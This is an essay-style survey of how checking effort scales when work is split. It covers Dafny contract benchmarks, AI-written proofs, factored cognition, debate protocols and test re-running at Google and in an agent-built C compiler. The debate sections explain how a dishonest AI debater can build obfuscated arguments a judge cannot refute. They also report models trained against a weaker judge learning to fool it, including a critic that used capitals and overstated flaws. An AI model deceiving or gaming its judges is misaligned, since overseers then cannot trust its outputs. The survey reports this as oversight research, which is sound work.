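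Cobleigh also worked on the rover study, which describes the 2006 results more favourably. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that, for most of the 13 properties of two of the systems, splitting performed better than checking the whole and needed a contract with only one state. Both descriptions can be true, because the work grows exponentially with the number of components. If each extra component multiplies the work by ten, a split that cuts the work a hundredfold allows only two more components for the same total work.

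Someone also has to find a good split. There are 511 ways to divide ten components into two groups and 524,287 ways to divide twenty, so trying them all is practical only for small systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues had a similar problem when they split systems into more than two parts. They looked for the best order in which to separate the components, but some of the larger systems had too many orders to generate, so they reused the order that had worked on a smaller version.

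A person who understands the design can sometimes see where to divide it. Cache coherence protocols keep the copies of data in a computer's processors consistent, and proofs about them usually depend on finding a large invariant for the whole protocol. In the standard MSI protocol, each copy is modified, shared or invalid. Somebody saw that MSI contains two simpler protocols, one without the shared state and one without the modified state, so the proof could be divided. *Towards composable proofs of cache coherence protocols* (2026) describes a separate proof for each, using local invariants, and a further proof that MSI behaves like the two combined.

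### One missing line

Language models might supply such insight more cheaply than experts. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a contract above each function, and the verifier tries to prove that the code fulfils it. Each program in the benchmark has two to five functions that use one another's results. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain, each passing its result to the next. Xu and colleagues removed the contracts and asked models to restore them.

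On earlier benchmarks, which mostly test single functions, models produced programs that passed verification more than 58% of the time. On DafnyCOMP's chains, the best model succeeded on 2% of the programs within eight tries, and most models succeeded on less than 1%.

The first version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* (2025) gives an example of a correct program that fails verification because one postcondition is too weak. The function digitSum adds up the digits of a number, so 482 gives 14. The next function requires an input that is not negative. A sum of digits is never negative, but the model left this fact out of digitSum's contract. Dafny uses only that contract, not digitSum's code, when it checks the second function's input. The contract doesn't rule out a result such as −5, so Dafny rejects the program.

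Adding the line "the result is at least 0" fixes this. But if the model writes "the result is greater than 0", Dafny rejects digitSum itself, because the digits of 0 add up to 0. A useful contract has to be strong enough for the next function to rely on, but no stronger than what the code can guarantee. *Re:Form* (2025), an earlier project on training models to write Dafny, describes the same difficulty, in that the contracts of interacting functions must respect both constraints on the whole program and the overlap between the inputs each function can handle.

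In a longer chain, the contracts in between may also have to state the missing fact. If the first function sorts a list and the fifth relies on it being sorted, the contracts of the second, third and fourth must all state that they keep it sorted, even if sorting has nothing to do with their own work. If every later function needs a different fact from the first, a chain of five needs 10 such statements and a chain of ten needs 45. The contracts can therefore grow quadratically even though the number of interfaces grows linearly. They stay short only if each function needs little from much earlier ones, as in Towers of Hanoi.

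Xu and colleagues suggest that dependencies between contracts grow with the square of the number of functions. Their evidence is that success fell about 14-fold when programs had 3.2 times as many functions. This doesn't establish quadratic growth, because success would also fall steeply if each contract had an independent chance of being wrong.

### What the 2% measures

Still, independent mistakes do not seem to explain the whole drop. If a model had a 58% chance of getting each function's contract right, it would succeed on 34% of chains of two and 7% of chains of five. The best model succeeded on 2%, which is lower than both.

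But the earlier benchmarks used different functions. Xu and colleagues chose functions with unusually complicated control flow for DafnyCOMP, so some of the drop could come from harder functions rather than from joining them. A fair comparison would test the same functions separately and in chains. The procedure may also have differed. According to *AxDafny* (2026), DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, returns the verifier's error messages to the model so it can repair its answer. In DafnyCOMP's first version, a model had up to eight attempts at writing the contracts, all from the same prompt.

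How that first version was built suggests that feedback matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs from Python into Dafny, including the contracts. It worked on one small fragment at a time, had Dafny check each one, and revised the program up to ten times in response to errors. This produced 564 verified programs from 1,200 attempts, and Xu and colleagues kept 300 for the benchmark. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4 on those 300, it succeeded on only 3.3% within eight tries, even though it had already written working contracts for all of them. The first task was easier, though, because the model was also writing the code. According to the 2026 version, models still struggle when they use more computation at test time, so extra attempts alone aren't a substitute for feedback.

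The translation succeeded for 47% of programs whose functions formed a chain, but for less than 8% of those whose functions called one another in arbitrary patterns. This fits the view that how hard contracts are to write depends on how the parts connect.

The scores differ between the two versions. In the first, the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 7% instead of 2%. The first version also gives an average of 3.69%, but the scores in its table average about 1.3%. Success was rare in both versions, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

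Xu and colleagues classified 900 failures for the first version. In 39% of them, the contract did not carry the necessary facts from one function to the next. In another 22%, the code and its contract contradicted each other; one model asserted that 0 is at least 1.

### When someone else has written the statements

Proving a statement inside a large project is difficult even when people have already written all the contracts. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 500 theorems from 23 software verification projects in Lean. On average, each theorem directly used about 12 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project, and about 38 counting those it relied on indirectly.

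The table shows the success rate of the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, by the length of the longest chain of definitions and lemmas behind a theorem. In one version of the test, the model received only the items relevant to a known proof. In the other, it received as much of the whole project as would fit.

| Longest chain | Relevant items only | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
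| 4 to 6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |

These figures are reliable only as a trend, because every figure in the first column is below Gemini's overall success rate of 41.0%, which is impossible if the rows cover all the theorems. Other results support the same trend. Given only the relevant items, Gemini proved 47.6% of the theorems from the 21 smaller projects and 17.6% of those from the two largest.

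Giving Gemini the whole project lowered its success rate by only 6 percentage points, so finding the relevant items was a small part of the difficulty. Intermediate statements made a bigger difference. On a subset of 100 theorems, Gemini succeeded 65% of the time when it was given the statements, but not the proofs, of earlier lemmas in the same file, and 41% of the time without them. Lemmas play the same role in a proof as contracts do in a program, and finding them is much of the work of a proof.

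VeriSoftBench tests models from late 2025, and in each task the model has to prove one statement it is given. Unlike DafnyCOMP, it therefore doesn't test whether models can decide what the statements should be.

### Contracts in plain English

A contract might be easier for a language model to write in ordinary language. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tried this with NLForge, a system that looks for memory errors in C programs, such as using memory after the program has released it. NLForge starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers. For each function, a model writes a short summary of what memory the function reserves and releases and what its callers must ensure, for example that "p must not have been previously freed". The model then checks each function using the summaries of the functions it calls instead of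 their code.

Li and Song compared NLForge with giving a model the entire program at once. On the Juliet tests, a collection of artificial programs with known faults, checking part by part reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96. For Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, it raised them from 63 to 137.

It would be easy to conclude that strong models benefit and weak ones don't, but the other results don't support this. On programs with linked lists and similar data structures, Sonnet's false alarms rose from 110 to 206. And on Juliet, the false alarms of another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 307 to 183. Adding up all three groups of tests gives a clearer picture:

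| Model | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, part by part | Missed bugs, whole program | Missed bugs, part by part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 267 | 307 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 106 | 277 | 218 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 490 | 364 | 65 | 113 |
| Total | 863 | 948 | 301 | 216 |

Splitting the work left the total number of wrong answers at 1,164, with 85 fewer missed bugs and 85 more false alarms. That is an improvement if a missed bug does more harm than a false alarm, and the competition that supplied these tests penalises a missed bug twice as heavily. The benefit was most consistent on the group that includes code from real programs, where all three models missed fewer bugs, but that group contains only 109 tests.

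Plain-English contracts take very little human effort, because a model both writes and applies them. But nothing independent checks them, and Li and Song warn that if a summary leaves out a condition, the mistake can spread to every function that relies on that summary. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes on a slightly larger set of the same kinds of tests, but left 247 of them undecided.

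### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can now supply contracts and proofs on a large scale. Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for finding bugs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of seL4's.

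OSS-Fuzz relies on *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Passing these tests doesn't show that a crash is impossible. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a project that automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and in the process found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

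EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

OpenNET reports that a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Proofs this long need many intermediate statements about loops and functions, which serve as contracts inside the proof. Nobody has to read them. If one is false or too weak, Rocq rejects the proof and Claude has to try again. A bad internal contract therefore wastes computing time but cannot hide a crash, whereas a bad summary in NLForge can. With a proof checker, writing internal contracts mainly takes computing time.

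The outer specification was easy to write for a different reason. "The program does not crash" means the same for every library, and the existing tests already determined how to run each one. It is also a weak requirement, since the online shop's payment module could meet it and still charge 40 cents for an order of 40 euros. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for the format. People had also written that specification long before.

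### Joining the libraries

Each guarantee covers one test program, and apparently none of the proofs spans several of the 123 libraries. Another program might call a library's functions in a different order than the test does, or pass them data that the test never would, and the no-crash proof would not cover it. To combine two libraries safely, an engineer needs contracts that state what each library requires from any program that uses it. A proof about a complete test program doesn't have to supply such contracts in reusable form.

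Some proofs cross the boundary between a program and the library it uses. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), two companies present what they believe is the first published proof to cover the entire behaviour of a Linux program that contains its own copy of glibc, the standard C library. The proof is about the finished machine code, so it does not assume a bug-free compiler. The companies combined AI models with guidance from human experts, and they want to build a framework they can reuse for other programs. This initial result shows that a proof can cover both sides of such a boundary, but not how the effort grows as programs get larger.

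For ordinary software, the outer specification usually doesn't exist yet. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe the code of a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that a proof of this kind covers only the model's description of the code and the properties it chose to state. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the 123 libraries are consistent with it. Claude could write 180 million lines of proof for them partly because nobody had to work out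 from scratch what each library was supposed to do.

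## Can work that rests on judgement be split into checkable pieces?

Much delegated work, such as research, strategy and design, has no outer specification, and nobody could write one before the work begins. The question "Should the online shop offer free delivery?" has better and worse answers, but nobody can use a proof assistant to tell them apart. The main proposal for checking such work is to keep dividing the question until a person can judge each piece in a few minutes.

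### A tree of small questions

The research organisation Ought called this idea "factored cognition". *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can pass up to 100 smaller questions to copies of herself. The copies also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy can delegate too, two levels of delegation can involve 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes or has to understand the whole problem.

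Suppose the shop gets 1,000 orders a month and customers pay for delivery. A tree for the question "Would free delivery raise monthly profit?" might look like this:

1. How much does the shop earn on an average order, before delivery? €12.
2. How much does a delivery cost? €5.
3. How many orders would the shop get with free delivery? 1,400 a month.
   - How many does it get now? 1,000.
   - How much did orders rise when it tried free delivery in March? By 40%.

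With free delivery the shop would earn 1,400 × €7, or €9,800 a month. It now earns €12,000, so the answer is no. Someone can check that 1,400 follows from 1,000 and 40% without knowing that the question is about profit. If each question leads to only a few others, the work of checking grows linearly with the number of questions.

However, checking these answers won't reveal that a question is missing. Perhaps many of the new customers in March came back in April and paid for delivery, but nobody asked whether they did. Whoever checks the top of the tree has to notice that omission.

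*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned such trees into a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question into pieces, an AI model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it better at helping with harder questions in the next round.

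Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in those examples, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

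### Ten minutes each

Ought (2018) tried to answer this question with Relay, a set-up in which people take turns on a shared workspace with a strict time limit. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers used it on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes, the notes and code went to a second player who had seen none of the earlier work, and so on until someone found the correct answer. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

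The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes or about seven turns per problem, so many relays may have stopped too early. The longest relay, which is more informative, went through 41 players and almost seven hours of work without success, probably because of one wrong line of code that remained until the end. The program had become too complicated for anyone to understand it and find the bug in ten minutes.

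Some players in Ought's relay experiment spent their whole turn reading, since the notes could run to ten pages. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Those notes gave the player all the necessary information and nothing else. Ought concluded only that relays are probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. The experiment also didn't require anyone to split the problem, so it tested handoffs between players more than the division of a problem into a tree of subproblems.

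Ought (2020) reports a second experiment, which tested whether people can *check* an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with supporting sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps without seeing the others, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

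At the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of the verdicts were correct. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, not much better than chance, because judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but none connected the excitement to the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges did not notice the missing connection. At one setting, judges passed nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence.

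Other claims depended on the review as a whole. For example, a quotation could be ironic, but the context that showed this was sometimes scattered over 5,000 characters, so no short quotation could convey it. Ought suggested addressing this with larger trees and written rebuttals but had not tested them.

### Do hard problems split at all?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such results were predictable. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he argues that companies have strong incentives to divide intellectual work well but still do it badly. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, she doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would write a much better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries to solve this problem. He argues that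 good interfaces and coordination are scarce, and that splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones requires enormous amounts of both.

Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But he argues that a general method must also be able to divide every sub-problem, and that a single sub-problem it can't divide can spoil the result. He also expects large trees to select for persuasive answers over correct ones, because the people at each level choose which answers to pass to the level above.

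An engineer who shares this scepticism describes design teams of ten in which everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, and nobody would have seen that without understanding both. The engineer thinks the projects would have collapsed if the ten people had been replaced by a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

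Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of one AI model, unlike employees, can share a goal, so there is less office politics. Developers also need to work out a detailed procedure for cooperation only once, whereas a company has to train each new person. Wentworth accepts the point about training, but says that such procedures should then be central to the proposals and that researchers should test them on people now. Defenders also point to scale, since a tree with two sub-questions per question and a hundred levels would involve 2¹⁰⁰ copies. Wentworth answers that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

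The relay results do little to settle this question. One of the defenders predicted before the games began that ten-minute turns would be too short for the harder problems, and still thinks 30-minute turns would have gone much better.

Wentworth's examples are also mostly about producing work in pieces rather than checking it. Christiano and colleagues agree that solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. Their method lets the trained model work on the whole problem and uses pieces only for the training signal. A contract that is hard to write clause by clause might still be easy to check that way. The film reviews are better evidence about checking, and they suggest that checking in pieces also misses things, at least with short trees and untrained judges.

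### Following one path through the tree

Even a good tree may be too big to write down. A tree with six levels and ten sub-claims per claim has a million claims at the bottom. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids writing out the tree. One AI makes a claim and supports it with sub-claims. A second AI attacks the sub-claim it thinks is false, the first defends it with further sub-claims, and so on until they reach something a person can judge. In the tree above, this takes six choices instead of a million checks. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes compares debate with amplification using the example of choosing a destination. In amplification, copies of a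 model work on the sub-tasks, while in debate two models each propose a destination and criticise the proposals.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a large change to a program:

1. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function through that input to show that the value is right.
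3. The critic objects to one line of the trace, which calls a library.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use.

The judge only has to look up the version number.

Debate is much like the way a referee finds one wrong step in an exact computation. The referee can tell which half contains the mistake by comparing the two parties' states, but in a debate the honest AI has to know which sub-claim to attack.

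### A false argument with no visible flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*. Both sides know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither can find the faulty step.

Suppose both debaters know that a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but to identify it, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is infeasible if the number is large enough.

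Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, because the honest side might convince a judge that factoring is unusually hard. Their physics arguments had no such feature for the honest side to point to, and a general method can produce more arguments like them. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because it infers a false claim from a true one. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and nobody knows which. She can defend each assertion the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, with only one false.

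Each of those assertions has a 99.9% chance of being true, yet the conclusion is certainly false. A judge cannot simply distrust all arguments of this length, because honest ones can look just the same. The table shows the chance that every step of an honest argument is right, if errors are independent:

| Steps | Each step 99.9% certain | Each step 99.99% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% |
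| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |

When an argument has a thousand steps, the verdict depends on whether the judge is 99.9% or 99.99% sure of each one, and few people can distinguish those levels of confidence. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to expect of a judge.

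Spot checks help only if there are many flaws. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge has to check 950 at random for a 95% chance of finding it. With 10 false steps, 258 checks give the same chance of finding at least one, and with 100, only 29 are needed. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. Searching the whole argument takes work proportional to its length, which debate was meant to avoid.

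Amplification has the same weakness. A tree of questions may include some that the model can't answer, and people can't always tell such a tree from a good one without examining all of it.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *prover–estimator debate*, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The *prover* splits a claim into sub-claims, and the *estimator* states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the direction is right, and loses if it is wrong. The process repeats on the chosen sub-claim, and a human judges the last one.

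Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, nine true and one false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which is false. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can only guess where these probabilities are wrong, so gains almost nothing on average.

The main theorem shows that an honest prover can earn a positive average reward against any estimator if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable. It also shows that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero with computation comparable to hers, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

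An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as its least certain sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. In the worst case, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and exactly a quarter of them are wrong each time. The conclusion is then always wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument has a thousand steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion always wrong if exactly one step fails each time.

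The protocol therefore protects against false arguments partly by rejecting true ones that are just as fragile. A programmer would have to supply enough overlapping tests that no single test mattered much. The protocol suits questions with many independent pieces of evidence, but it leaves much of Barnes and Christiano's problem unsolved, because they wanted to recognise honest arguments that are long and fragile.

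It is also unclear how much work the protocol saves. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator has to be more precise than this, and the proof's bound on its computation grows with the square of the precision. Each extra level therefore multiplies the bound by 16, so the bound grows more slowly than the full tree only if every claim has more than 16 sub-claims. The bound also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* sub-claims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. A real estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem does not show that, for arguments of realistic size, the protocol would take less work than reading the full argument.

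An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Training AI systems to debate

The first direct test of the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about long passages of text. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure, but their experiment cannot rule scale out because it included no model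 larger than 8 billion parameters.

A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that peak and the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers.

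The critic tried to fool the judge as well. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic used bold type and capital letters and declared that solutions had catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers limited the length of its criticism because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. They acknowledge that the limit may also have cut off valid objections. The experiment supports the use of a critic, but it does not test whether checking one path through a huge tree is enough, because the judge read each debate in full.

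Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues its case without an opponent. On code, logic and mathematics, debate led to better judgements only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy, but the results don't show how debate would work for a strategy or a design.

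### Grading the steps or the result

Researchers have also trained models to grade every step of an AI's reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a grader on the labels. When the grader picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, its pick was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on whether final answers were right.

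DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 (2025) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reward individual steps. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to decide whether a given step was correct. They also warned that models learn to exploit a grader that is itself a model. Instead, they rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Rewarding final results is much less useful for work such as economic policy because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the results can take years to appear.

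## What re-checking costs as a project grows

Long tasks often involve revising earlier work. A part that passed its check in the first week may need checking again in the third because someone has changed it or something it relies on. The simple model of checking effort counts each check only once, so it leaves out this repeated work.

Suppose the online shop gains features one at a time. Each feature comes with 10 tests, and after adding a feature the developers run every test they have. The first feature takes 10 test runs, the second 20 and the hundredth 1,000. For *n* features, the total is

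10 × (1 + 2 + ... + *n*) = 5*n*(*n* + 1)

Ten features take 550 test runs and a hundred take 50,500, so a project ten times as large needs about 92 times as many. The number of runs grows quadratically because it depends on the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, and both grow with the project.

The developers could run all the tests less often, or run only the tests that a change might affect. The last column of this table assumes that each new feature can affect only its own tests and those of four other features.

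| Features | All tests, after every feature | All tests, after every tenth feature | Affected tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 550 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 50,500 | 5,500 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 5,005,000 | 505,000 | 49,900 |

Running all the tests once every ten features cuts the number of runs to about a tenth, but the total number of tests run still grows 92-fold between 100 features and 1,000. Developers also learn of a failure later and then have to work out which of the ten features caused it. Running only the affected tests makes the total grow linearly, as long as the number of tests each feature can affect stays the same while the shop grows. This requirement is the third view's condition, applied to repeated checks.

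### Google's test runs

*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) describes TAP, a central system that tested most of Google's two billion lines of code. Developers submitted a change every second on average, and TAP originally tested each change separately. The rate of changes and the number of tests both grew roughly linearly, so the computing power this required grew quadratically.

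TAP uses both remedies. It selects tests using files in which developers list what each package of code needs, following these links backwards from the changed files to every test that depends on them, directly or indirectly. Memon and colleagues studied a month of data from 2016, with about 500,000 changes and 5.5 million test targets (a target is a test or a group of tests that run together). Running every target on every change would have meant 2.75 trillion runs. The data contain about 4 billion outcomes, including those for tests that TAP selected but postponed, so selection kept about one in 700 of the possible runs.

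That was still too many, because a single change could affect as many as 1.6 million targets. TAP therefore collected changes for about 45 minutes at busy times, then ran each affected test once on the latest version of the code. Some of these batches contained 4.2 million tests, and developers sometimes waited up to nine hours for a result.

Nearly all this testing found nothing. About 91% of the targets passed at least once and never failed. Excluding flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code, only 1.23% of targets ever revealed a change that broke or fixed something. According to slides by Google engineers, 96% of changes altered no test result at all. For the rest, a perfect selector, which would have to know the results in advance, could have skipped more than 98% of the selected tests.

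As a practical substitute, Memon and colleagues used distance, the number of dependency links between a changed file and a test. Tests more than ten links away rarely revealed a breakage. In a simulation, running only the tests within ten links reduced computing by 42%, and running only those within six reduced it by 55%, both without missing a breakage. However, they derived these limits from the same data, and they warn that the limits may not suit other companies or even other groups at Google.

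Savings of this size also do little to offset growth. If the cost is quadratic, a company that cuts it by 55% will be spending as much as before once its codebase is about 1.5 times as large. The cost would become linear only if the number of tests within six links of a change stopped growing with the codebase. The simulation did not examine whether that happens.

Later experience at Google suggests that selecting tests by dependency does not limit the work enough on its own. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAP's designers had expected this selection to control demand, but by 2012 Google was running low on machines to run the tests. Without further limits, demand would grow by a double-digit percentage every year. The paper does not compare that growth with the growth of the code, so it is unclear whether the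 underlying demand is still quadratic.

Google's newer method uses a machine-learning model to pick the 25% of affected targets most likely to reveal a new fault. TAP runs these about every 20 minutes, between the full runs. On three months of data, these targets caught 85% of the changes that broke something, and the median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. Even a random 25% of targets caught 56%, because a bad change often breaks several tests and running any one of them reveals it. TAP still does the full runs to catch the 15% of bad changes that the model's selection misses.

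### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported similar difficulties on a project that AI agents had written from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

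That is about 20 cents a line, excluding Carlini's own time. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini doesn't say how much of the $20,000 was spent on checking.

At first the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

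Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Mixing the two compilers is possible because C compilers translate files separately and follow shared conventions for joining the results. Those conventions existed long before the project, and they let the agents fix different files in parallel.

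This still missed some faults, in which a pair of files worked when Claude's compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both. To find these pairs, Carlini used *delta debugging*, which shrinks a failing case step by step until only the parts needed for the failure remain.

A search like this needs far fewer builds than there are pairs. Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files, which form 523,776 pairs, and one pair is faulty. If the files are put in order and Claude's compiler handles only the first *m*, the build fails when those *m* files include both members of the faulty pair. Repeated halving finds the smallest such *m* in ten builds, and file *m* is one of the two. Another ten builds, with Claude's compiler always handling that file, find the other.

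Twenty builds can therefore find one bad pair among half a million. But each further bad pair needs its own search, and the method works only when the whole program visibly fails and every part has a trusted replacement. A team writing a new compiler for an old language meets both conditions, but a team designing a new product usually has no trusted replacement like GCC.

Towards the end of the project, Claude often broke existing functions when it added new ones. Carlini set up *continuous integration*, which automatically tests each change to the shared code, with stricter rules to block changes that broke something. To save time, agents could also run a quick version with only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had its own sample and used it every time, so it could recognise when a test that used to pass began to fail. A 10% sample will usually miss a change that breaks one test, but it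 catches a change that breaks 20 tests about 88% of the time.

Re-checking did not make the compiler easier to extend. Carlini tried hard to remove its remaining limitations, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking features that already worked. One limitation involved a global property, the total size of the code. To start on some processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for this, but the result took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that part.

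### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of breakage more systematically. It gave agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. At every stage the agent received a new specification and the code it had written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The benchmark then ran hidden tests of the new features and reran all the tests from earlier stages.

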